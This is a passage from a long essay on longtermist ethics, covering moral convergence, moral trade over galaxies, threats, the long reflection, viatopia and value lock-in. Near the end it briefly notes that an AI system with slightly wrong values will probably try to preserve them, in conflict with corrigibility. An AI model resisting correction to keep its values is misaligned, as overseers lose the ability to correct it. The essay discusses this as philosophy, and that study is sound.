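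If the two hedonists have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of twenty such questions, independently, they have about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all of them. With fifty questions, the chance falls to about half of one per cent. These figures may be too low, because the hedonists' shared biology should make them more likely to agree on other questions if they agree on one. Forethought still thinks that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce full agreement, which it compares to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. How much this matters depends on how exact values have to be. On an easygoing view, two roughly similar kinds of bliss may both be fine.

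Reflection has free parameters too. Carlsmith has an example about holidays. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She would pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, so she has reason to fix this. She can do it by giving up any one of the three preferences, and she gets a different favourite city each time:

- If she gives up preferring Los Angeles to New York, New York comes first.
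- If she gives up preferring New York to San Francisco, San Francisco comes first.
- If she gives up preferring San Francisco to Los Angeles, Los Angeles comes first.

Consistency requires her to drop something but doesn't determine what. People who reflect on ethics make many such choices, and they also have to decide how much to trust an intuition against a simple theory and how far from their present values they are willing to go. Two walkers who leave the same spot at an angle of one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about a mile and three-quarters apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people who agree about ethics now have done very little of this reflection, and small differences between them could still leave them far apart. A moral truth that people tended to reach from different starting points would bring their views back together, but an antirealist can't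 appeal to one.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that even one person has a single set of idealised values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether her idealised values are egoistic then depends on whether her ideal reflection includes reading the novel. She calls it brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a better way to live.

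We can't say which version of her is right without knowing what counts as ideal reflection. We could look for a method that is correct for everyone, such as giving her full information. But full information would include the novel and anything else that might hijack her mind, and it is odd to appeal to an objectively correct method while rejecting objective moral truths. We could base the method on her present attitudes, but these may be too muddled to determine one. Basing it on her idealised attitudes would be circular, since we need the method to find out what those attitudes are.

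Carlsmith concludes that people cannot simply aim to become who they would be in ideal conditions. They have to decide, partly here and now, which of their possible selves to listen to. This may be a reasonable way to live, but it makes agreement less likely, because different people will decide differently. It also doesn't protect their moral beliefs from debunking. Dale and Saad point out that if someone would drop a moral belief on learning where it came from, then evidence about its origin counts against the belief by that person's own standards.

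### When the right values look alien

Forethought thinks that if moral realism is true, the correct ethics would probably strike most people as very weird, and perhaps alien, whereas optimists often picture it as a better version of what they already care about. If moral truth doesn't depend on human attitudes, those attitudes may be far from it. And if Street is right that natural selection shaped them, it didn't favor attitudes for being close to the truth.

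This makes it much harder to judge a future from the present, because a civilisation that had found the moral truth might look as repellent to us as one that had been completely corrupted. Our dislike of alien successors would also count for less, because if feeling and reasoning are enough to find the truth, some of them might find it before humans do. If someone hopes that the future will follow the moral truth, but would give up that hope if the truth turned out to require something she now finds horrible or pointless, then she wants the future to reflect her own values.

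Antirealists can't entirely avoid the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This being says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has understood something precious or gone badly wrong. He can at least decline to defer to it, and there may be no further fact about whether he was right to, whereas a realist who rejected the true morality because it looked this strange would be wrong.

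Strangeness is no evidence that a moral view is true, since nearly all strange moral views are presumably false. If Skarsaune is right, part of the truth is also familiar, and we could be much more confident that a galaxy full of agony is bad than that a galaxy full of dancing light is worthless.

The table compares the main views on the assumption that people have the time to inquire and the power to act.

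| Metaethical view | Would different minds converge? | Would they be accurate? | Would they be motivated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, if nothing connects moral truth with belief | Perhaps, if they have a similar history | Only by luck | Perhaps, but towards the wrong things |
| Realism with a discoverable truth, and internalism | Fairly likely among those willing to inquire | Fairly likely | Yes, to some degree, but many may avoid finding out |
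| Realism with a discoverable truth, and externalism | More likely, since learning the truth binds nobody | Fairly likely | Only if they already want to do what is best |
| Simple subjectivism | Unlikely | Very unlikely, because others would have to share the judge's present preferences | Yes, each by her own preferences |
| Idealised values, if all fully rational agents would want the same things | Yes, if they become fully rational | Yes, by the shared standard | Yes, if they become fully rational |
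| Idealised values, if each person chooses how to reflect | On broad questions perhaps, on details unlikely | Perhaps by their own standards, seldom by one another's | Only if they choose to follow their reflective selves |

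## Whether bargains between value systems could rescue most of the value

Suppose that after long reflection only one person in a thousand has the right values and wants to act on them. Everyone else wants comfort, status or the success of some misguided cause. The minority can't outvote the rest and may never persuade them, but it could offer them something in return for a better future. Forethought thinks such bargains are the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if that future is a narrow target. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

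### How moral trade works

A moral trade is an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better by that side's own moral standards. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither changes the other's mind, but Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents.

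People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out. If both send the money to Oxfam instead, $2,000 goes to a charity they both support. Ord also counts exchanges in which only one side has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat.

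Such trades are rare, and Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat when she isn't there, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A deposit that he forfeits if he cheats would help with the first worry, but no contract can establish what he would otherwise have done. Payment might also lead someone who doesn't care about animals to start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord thinks the gains from moral trade could be large, but doubts they could match those of ordinary trade.

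### Dividing the galaxies

The gains could be much larger in a civilisation deciding how to use the universe. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach.

Suppose the utilitarians are one in a thousand, and that without a deal each group would get galaxies in proportion to its numbers. The utilitarians would get 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect, and achieve about 0.1% of the value they think possible. With the deal, the majority gets the whole Milky Way, which is all it really wanted, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy, so they achieve almost all of that value. If the majority cared slightly about the other galaxies, the utilitarians could also offer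 it some of their wealth closer to home. Forethought expects most of this bargaining to happen before people settle space widely, so the two sides would be exchanging claims to places that nobody had reached.

The deal works because the two groups value different locations, but other differences could also make deals possible. One group might want planets that people can live on, and another might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Groups could also trade if some are more patient than others. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values a resource she will receive in a century at less than a hundredth of what it would be worth to her today, so a patient buyer could get it from her for little. The patient altruists who needed about 470 years of saving to own half the world's wealth might secure much of the far future sooner by buying such claims. Differences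 in attitudes to risk could allow trade too. If nobody can tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious group could sell its claim to a group more willing to take the risk.

Two groups can also share the same resources if some arrangement satisfies both. Suppose hedonists and people who prize wisdom have one galaxy each. If each group uses only its own galaxy, it gets one galaxy's worth of what it values. If they instead fill both galaxies with beings who are blissful and wise, and each group considers this 90 per cent as good as its ideal, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth.

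Advanced AI could make all these deals easier by enforcing contracts and finding exchanges that people would never have noticed. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority that did care could pay the owners of digital servants to treat them much better, as long as the better treatment cost the owners little. But the owners might then create more servants to collect more payments, which is the bad incentive Ord describes.

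### When two groups want everything

Trade helps much less when both sides hold linear views, because each can always use more resources. Suppose two groups have ten billion galaxies each, and each wants to fill the universe with a kind of bliss that the other considers worthless. Each group achieves half of the best possible value by its own standard, and neither can gain a galaxy unless the other loses one.

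Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that an arrangement that satisfied two equal groups could at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require an arrangement that was close to ideal on a hundred different views at once. Groups with similar values may have less to trade than groups with very different ones. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, each may have more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than from a deal with each other.

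People with linear preferences can still gain from a bargain if they share some goal that each of them values a little. Forethought imagines a million people who own a galaxy each. Each person can fill hers with simulations of herself or with happy civilisations. She values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, and doesn't value anyone else's simulations at all. If everyone acts alone, each person gets one galaxy of her own simulations, worth 1 to her. If everyone builds happy civilisations instead, there are a million galaxies of them, each worth a thousandth to her, for a total of 1,000.

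Each person would rather let the others contribute to the shared goal. If everyone else builds happy civilisations and she keeps her simulations, the outcome is worth about 1,001 to her. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this problem but found it surprisingly hard to make them work. A person might even alter her own mind to stop valuing the shared goal, so that she had no reason to contribute. Governments have solved the problem by taxing everyone, so Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goals they vote for.

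Forethought also suggests a solution that needs no government. A large enough universe may contain many distant agents who make decisions much as we do. Someone who contributes then has evidence that those agents are contributing too, and she can't expect to keep her own money while they give theirs. This argument relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Many philosophers reject that theory.

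Forethought has several doubts about the whole argument. People may share no goals, or they may share one that is worthless or cruel. Their preferences may also differ from those the argument assumes. For example, some people seem to spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good whatever its price, so making a shared goal cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most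 of their resources to people like Alice even if nobody carried out a threat.

Better technology may not help, because a device that makes promises binding could also make threats binding. Someone who has bound herself to a threat might have to carry it out even after it has failed.

A small amount of deliberate harm could cancel much of the good. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, and use the other 99 per cent perfectly. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If harm counts fifty times as much, the value falls to 0.49, just short of mostly-great. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the value is −0.01, worse than extinction.

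Harm might count for more because suffering matters more than happiness, or because the worst things take fewer resources to produce than the best. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't rule out every threat of this kind, and Forethought suspects it may be very hard to decide objectively what counts as one. It also admits it has not looked into threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, so nobody has a good estimate of how often people would carry out their threats.

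### Results for different moral views

The table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if nothing else prevented it. A "bounded" view here is one that sets a low limit on the value humanity can add.

| If the correct moral view is | People spend a small share of resources carrying out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods, and gives them similar weight | Likely | Likely |
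| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods, but gives bads much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, counts goods and bads separately, and limits both | Unlikely, and probably no better than extinction | Likely |
| Bounded, counts goods and bads separately, with no floor or a very low one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, and gives goods and bads similar weight | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims fit well with it | Unlikely, with the same exception |
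| Linear, and gives bads much more weight | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims fit well with it |

Two of the "likely" entries look too hopeful. If goods and bads count separately, a single bad star can stop a future from being mostly-great. Preventing threats would remove only the harm that people cause on purpose to gain leverage. A bargain would also have to eliminate nearly all the suffering from carelessness, cruelty or indifference, everywhere anyone settled.

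The table does support one precaution, which is to give a galaxy to each moral view that a single galaxy could satisfy. Doing this for a thousand views would use one 20-millionth of the galaxies within reach. How much this would be worth depends on how one compares bounded views with linear ones.

### MacAskill's revised estimate

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade moved him closer to 10 per cent, and he settled on 5 to 10 per cent after analysing them in more depth.

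He calls this his best guess, and he doesn't derive it from a model. It is an average over many possible futures, not the probability of a near-best one. His estimate would fit a 7 per cent chance of a best feasible future with every other outcome worth nothing, or a guaranteed future worth 0.07. It is also an average over moral views, so it depends on how one weighs them. In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill says that the prospect of trade puts the value comfortably above 1 per cent, at least if we set aside s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He calls this "a big caveat", and it matters here because threats could lead to such suffering.

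The revision greatly changes the comparison between survival and flourishing. MacAskill's example assumed an expected value of 0.1, which made perfecting the future worth 36 times as much as removing every risk to survival. At 0.05 it would be worth 76 times as much, and at 0.01 nearly 400 times. The more trade can achieve, the stronger the case for ensuring survival.

### What could prevent a good bargain

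If only a few people hold power, probably none of them will have the right values. If one person in a thousand has the right values, a randomly chosen group of ten rulers has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person. A group of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of ten thousand is almost certain to include some.

A small group is more likely than a large one to include nobody with the right values, but a reader of Forethought's summary pointed out that it is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of such people. If the value of the future rose in proportion to their share of power, the two effects would cancel out on average, but not if trade lets a small share achieve a lot. Suppose that one person in a thousand has the right values, and that one-thousandth of the power is enough to secure a future worth 0.9, where the best future is worth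 1. Spreading power widely then gives 0.9, while a randomly chosen dictator gives a one in a thousand chance of 1. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument he had in mind. Moorhouse added that the number of people able to do great harm may also grow with the number who hold power. Real dictators are also not chosen at random, and people who seek power tend to have worse values than average.

A majority could also prevent a bargain by banning things it doesn't want but a minority prizes. Forethought compares this to the bans in most rich countries on MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that most people don't value but some value highly. If a future majority found the best possible experiences repellent, it might forbid them in every galaxy, even those it had no plans to use. Elections might also reward people for voting to show loyalty to their group, even if they would have accepted a trade had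 one been offered.

The date of the bargain also matters. The woman described earlier would spend her first million dollars on herself and give away the rest. When she has $10,000, an extra dollar for herself is worth as much to her as $100 spent on doing good far away, so someone could buy $100 of her claims on distant galaxies for about a dollar. Once she has more than a million dollars, she will want the full $100 for those claims.

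That is a reason to bargain early. People who haven't yet worked out what they would want after reflection may also find it easier to agree on a fair procedure, because they don't know whom it will favour. But an early bargain might come before anyone has discovered the right values, so nobody would represent those values in it.

### Whether the minority could buy enough

Trade only serves values that someone with something to offer already holds. Ord accepts that trade guarantees improvement only by the traders' own standards. He thinks people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, if there is one, so trades would usually bring the world closer to it. That is reassuring if being close is good enough, but on a linear view, a world guided by slightly wrong values may miss most of the value it could have had.

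Even if some people have exactly the right values, they may not be able to buy much. The galaxy example works because the majority hardly wants the other galaxies. But Forethought notes that reflection and great wealth could each lead more people to value resources linearly, and so to want as many galaxies as they can get. Competition for the galaxies would then increase. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among everyone. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, that would still be only one in a hundred of those with linear preferences.

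Suppose everyone starts with equal resources, and the people with linear preferences buy out everyone else in equal shares. The altruists' share of the galaxies rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, but if the correct view is linear, the future is still worth only about 0.01. The altruists would have to make up one in twenty of the population for it to reach 0.5. These figures also assume that the altruists all want to use their galaxies in the same way, although even two hedonists may disagree about which experiences are best.

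This is a more serious problem for optimists than mistrust or bad laws, because better institutions wouldn't solve it. MacAskill accepts much of this argument, and lists linear preferences among the main challenges to his hopes for trade. Optimists can answer that people might bargain before their wants become linear, or pool their resources for goals they share. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse considers someone who feels sure that trade will lead to a great future, because other people can give her what she wants while giving up little themselves, and she can do the same for them. He thinks her position is weaker than it first appears but "not totally doomed".

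## Whether to keep values open or secure good ones early

An early bargain over the galaxies could make mistakes permanent before anyone notices them. If people delay the bargain, someone less scrupulous may seize the galaxies first, or competition and persuasion may change what the bargainers want. Anyone with influence over the long-term future faces the same choice between securing their current values and leaving open which values should prevail.

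Suppose a society can do either, and its prospects look like this on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1:

| | Inquiry continues and people act on it | Someone takes over, or values decay, before inquiry gets far |
|---|---|---|
| Secure present values now | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Keep values open | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Let *p* be the chance that inquiry continues. Keeping values open is better if

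0.6*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) > 0.2

which means that *p* has to be above about 27 per cent. I made these numbers up, but changing them shows which beliefs matter. Someone with an easygoing moral view might think present values would achieve 0.5, and she should wait only if *p* is above 82 per cent. Someone who expects reflection to achieve only 0.25, because people will reflect their way to different places, needs 75 per cent. So does someone who keeps the original figures but thinks a takeover would be as bad as a best feasible future is good. But if present values would achieve 0.05 or less, waiting is at least as good however dangerous it is.

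The top row also applies only if securing values works. An attempt might fail or start a war, and the "present values" would be those of whoever made the attempt.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a way to delay the choice of values safely. *The precipice* describes three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then work out what is worth wanting, in what Ord calls the long reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. Before each bold, irreversible step, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim, but they wouldn't have to settle every question in ethics. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill hoped for a goal that people with very different values could all support, so that they could coordinate on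 it.

Security has to come first because risk accumulates over time. If the chance of a takeover or collapse is 1 per cent a year, *p* falls below 27 per cent after about 130 years. MacAskill once suggested that the reflection might last a million years, which would require a yearly risk of about one in a million.

Hanson thinks the idea is terrible. He argues that many small choices push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks anything that could do it should be called a world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

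Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* makes a related objection, that nobody could remove existential risk without first creating the kind of political order the reflection was meant to decide on. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* reports a similar criticism, that near-total safety would probably require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement, so safety has to be traded off against keeping options open throughout, and the two can't be handled in separate stages.

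Ord guessed that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough for security. Whether that answers Hanson depends on which irreversible steps people want to delay. A rule against sending ships to other stars would be fairly easy to police, because launches are few and visible. But Ord's examples of steps to take only after reflection also include genetically improving human biology, which millions of parents could do privately. Hanson's objection seems to me right about that kind of change but much weaker about space settlement.

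Defenders have since made the proposal more modest. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he never meant it as an exact plan, and freezing progress for a thousand years isn't tenable. The essay still calls for people to reflect before they spread through space, and not to leave the transformation of the universe to unplanned private decisions. It adds that AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. If the reflection took ten years, the society in the table could accept a yearly risk of about 12 per cent.

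Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, doubts that AI can shorten it that much, because he thinks AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". This matters if wisdom takes years of living with a new idea. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies yet, because they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. It argues that fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed.

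### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, which doesn't commit anyone to a long pause. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) contrasts it with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but their designs have usually looked dreadful to later generations. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough if AI far more capable than any human creates many huge problems at once, because people will have to decide which to put first. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

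MacAskill's provisional answer borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time.

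*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the version MacAskill posted for discussion, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with an 80 per cent chance of survival would therefore qualify only if its surviving futures averaged at least 0.625 of the value of that outcome. MacAskill's estimate for our own society is 0.05 to 0.1.

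Taken literally, though, this definition doesn't require openness. A dictator who was certain to impose a future worth 0.6 would run a viatopia, even if nobody could ever change course. MacAskill partly allows for this by counting the whole history of a society as the outcome, so someone who thinks a future imposed by a dictator can't be near-best can rate it lower. But a person who cares only about results would have to accept that the dictatorship is a viatopia.

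A reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's essay compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. This is a fair but incomplete reply, because an education also changes what she wants. Wealth and technology likewise change what societies want, and they also make it easier for someone to seize control.

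Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't agree on how to help the better ones win. He thinks most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks we would need a metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepted it, and that we don't have one. He also thinks people often take up moral positions to gain status, which is hard to correct because they would lose status by admitting it. If he is right, the conditions that would let society work its way toward a good future are about as hard to specify as the good future itself.

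### Securing liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for keeping the institutions that liberal societies already have, which they define as democratically governed markets. They say institutions matter more than outcomes because nobody knows what the best future looks like. Their cautionary example is Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialisation, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and wrongly concluded that only a radical transition could address them. Liberal countries instead produced the welfare state, which he couldn't have predicted. Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

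They disagree with MacAskill most sharply about space. He worries that whoever reaches a resource first will keep it, and that this could waste almost all the value available. They reply that first owners rarely stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but trade moves resources to those who value them most, high prices encourage substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They argue that common ownership would be worse because it weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and that equal shares would be worse because every large project would require negotiating with countless owners.

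This is a good answer for an economy under one legal system, but a weaker one for a galaxy whose owner can defend it against everybody, since no court could break up her holdings. Markets also give people what they are willing to pay for. When one of MacAskill's readers suggested markets as a route to viatopia, Ord pointed out that an efficient market could leave one person with a wonderful life and eight billion in misery. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is a low standard. The reader agreed that redistribution was essential, as do Goldstein and Salib.

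The comparison with Marx has another weakness. Workers won the welfare state partly because employers and governments needed them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why that may stop being true. The digital servants couldn't vote, and even if they could, they wouldn't complain. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will have to include AI systems, perhaps after radical redesign, and that AI voters who can copy themselves could break democracy. So securing liberalism early would still leave some of the hardest questions about values open.

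Some agreements may be possible only early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) compares them to insurance, which you can't buy once lightning has struck your house. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning control of everything, and each values a share *s* of the universe at √*s*. Each rates the gamble at 0.5 and an equal split at about 0.71, so both gain by promising to share equally. Once one has won, it has no selfish reason to make that promise. The gain disappears if both value resources linearly, because half the universe for certain is then worth as much as an even chance of all of it.

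### Whether a rule for openness is itself a lock-in

One compromise is to make early decisions that expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. It also describes Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill recommends something similar for AI rights and space resources, where he thinks nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

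If Jefferson's rule against perpetual laws never expires, it is itself a perpetual law. If it does expire, some generation may fail to renew it and pass a perpetual law instead. A rule that came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each time, would have only about a 28 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. A rule that kept values open for as long as a long reflection might take would have to be much harder to repeal, and so would permanently rule out some values, including those of anyone who believes that the true faith must govern forever.

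I think such a rule, if it works, is therefore a mild form of value lock-in, though it leaves a very wide range of values possible.

Rules for keeping values open seem to need, at a minimum, a ban on taking away other people's ability to change course. They would have to stop anyone from gaining enough power to repeal the ban alone, or from making AI-enforced laws with no end date. They would also have to leave people free to argue and to move between communities, and protect them from having their minds altered so that they could never change their views. The rules would need a slow amendment process too. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill mentions as a possible viatopia, is similar. In it, communities pursue their own visions, nobody may impose one on others, and anyone may leave. Goldstein and Salib imagine a federation with several levels, the widest of which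 covers much of the settled universe and sets only the rules needed for peaceful relations.

Even this minimal rule would need enforcement. Settlers who left for another galaxy could drop the rule on arrival, so somebody would have to delay their departure or send guardians with them. Forethought suggests acting while hardly anyone has a reason to object, by adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Hanson's worry about world government applies here too, though to a much smaller degree.

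The minimal rule also does nothing for the contented digital servants, because a right to leave is useless to a mind designed never to want to leave. Protecting them would mean securing a particular moral view early. Leaving the matter open would in practice favour the owners, who MacAskill expects will get used to the benefits and resist any later change. A temporary law on AI rights therefore needs to specify what happens when it lapses, because whichever arrangement becomes the default has a large advantage.

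Another compromise is to secure a way of forming moral views instead of the views themselves. MacAskill recommends this for AI systems. An AI whose method of moral reasoning is slightly wrong may correct itself, but one with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. In August 2025 he thought companies were unlikely to build systems that were morally uncertain and wanted to do whatever is best. He expected companies to prefer predictable moral judgements that caused no political controversy. He also saw a conflict with corrigibility, since a system that follows its own moral reasoning may be less willing to let people correct it.

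### Seeking power

If only very exact values make the future good, and nobody else will come to share a person's values, it may seem that the person should seek as much power as possible instead of trying to persuade others. In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by comparing a world where hardly any minds with different starting points converge on the same values, even under good conditions, with one where a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intermediate world, where humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, is less likely than people suppose, because they doubt that shared human preferences are specific enough.

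In the world without convergence, suppose you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all of it. You spend your life seeking power and end up with a hundred times as much. The future is now worth a millionth of that maximum, so you have gained about one part in a million.

In the world with broad convergence, suppose the chance of survival is 0.8 and the value of surviving futures is 0.1. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 gains

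0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

which is also one part in a million. Raising the value of surviving futures by one in a million gains 0.8 parts in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a devoted person could do more than either, and conclude that we should mostly act as if we live in the world with convergence.

The comparison also depends on how likely each world is. If cooperative work in the converging world gains ten times as much as power-seeking does in the other, cooperation is better as long as the chance that we are in the converging world is more than one in eleven. If the gains are equal, cooperation is better only if the converging world is the more likely of the two.

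The two achievements also differ in difficulty. Ten million people could each hold a ten-millionth of all power at the same time. But if contributions to survival simply add up, only 20,000 people could each contribute one in 100,000 before the risk was gone. The calculation therefore compares a moderately successful power-seeker with a much more exceptional altruist. The other factor has more room for improvement, since 900,000 people could each add one in a million to it.

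The argument is weakest for people who already have a lot of power. The head of a leading AI company might believe he has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control of everything. In the world without convergence, that chance is worth 0.01 to him, ten thousand times the gain in the example. To do as much good in the converging world, he would have to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, or the value of surviving futures by about 1.25 points. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who can multiply his power enormously, but those are the people it would be most useful to dissuade.

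MacAskill's other reason is that he cares less about what happens if there is no convergence. In that case, he expects his values after reflection to be closer to common sense and less concerned with filling the cosmos. He calls this reason much more debatable, and someone who would still want to fill the cosmos after reflection has no reason to accept it.

Forethought gives reasons that apply more widely. People who try to create more for everyone get more help than people who try to take a larger share for themselves. Behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who you would be, you would want everyone to try to create more. And you should doubt that you would use great power as nobly as you expect. This last reason applies most strongly to the company head, because his success would leave no one able to correct him. MacAskill accepts some efforts to gain influence, such as those of abolitionists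 and campaigners for women's suffrage, who spent decades building theirs. He favours methods that work better when you are right, such as public argument.

MacAskill's own model, in which the value of the future is the product of separate factors, also gives some support to concentrated power. A single ruler who did equally well on all five issues could average only 0.36 on each and still match the average of 0.03 that five independent factors give, because her high scores would all occur together. MacAskill accepts that one decision-maker can be better in this model. But the result depends on the ruler getting either everything right or everything wrong, and on a fair chance of getting a good ruler.

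### Preventing extinction or improving values

Supporters of a long reflection have reason to put survival first, since a civilisation that survives with its options open can improve its values later. Goldstein and Salib think longtermists overestimate the chance of bad futures. If so, surviving futures are worth more than MacAskill supposes, which strengthens the case for putting survival first. People who want to secure good values now have to put values first, because they think the opportunity will pass. A convinced power-seeker sees little point in saving a civilisation that other people will run. Viatopia requires attention to both survival and values, since its definition includes the risk of extinction as well as what follows if we survive.

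If the probability of survival is 0.8 and the value of surviving futures is 0.1, raising the probability by one percentage point adds 0.001 to expected value, while raising the value by one point adds 0.008. Improving surviving futures is therefore the better use of effort, unless a point of value is more than eight times as hard to gain as a point of survival.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to improve the values of the far future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) claims only that improving the future is comparable in priority to ensuring that humanity survives. He thinks improving the future has more at stake and gets less attention, but is probably harder to do. He also says he hasn't vetted his proposals deeply, and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

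The value of a reform depends heavily on its chance of doing harm. Suppose a reform has a 55 per cent chance of raising the value of surviving futures by one point and a 45 per cent chance of lowering it by one. Its expected gain is a tenth of a point, or 0.0008 in overall expected value, which is less than the gain from a sure extra point of survival. If slightly better knowledge raised the chance of success to 60 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.0016, which is more than the gain from the point of survival. This is a good argument for more research, which MacAskill says is often the most important next step.

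Preventing pandemics and nuclear war would protect values as well as lives. A disaster that killed billions without ending humanity might destroy today's democracies, and Forethought expects the survivors to be less trusting and less open-minded. Slowing the fastest period of AI development would give people more time both to make the systems safe and to decide what they are for. But improving safety can conflict with protecting values. A single project to build superintelligence might be safer than a race between several, but whoever ran it could end up governing the world.
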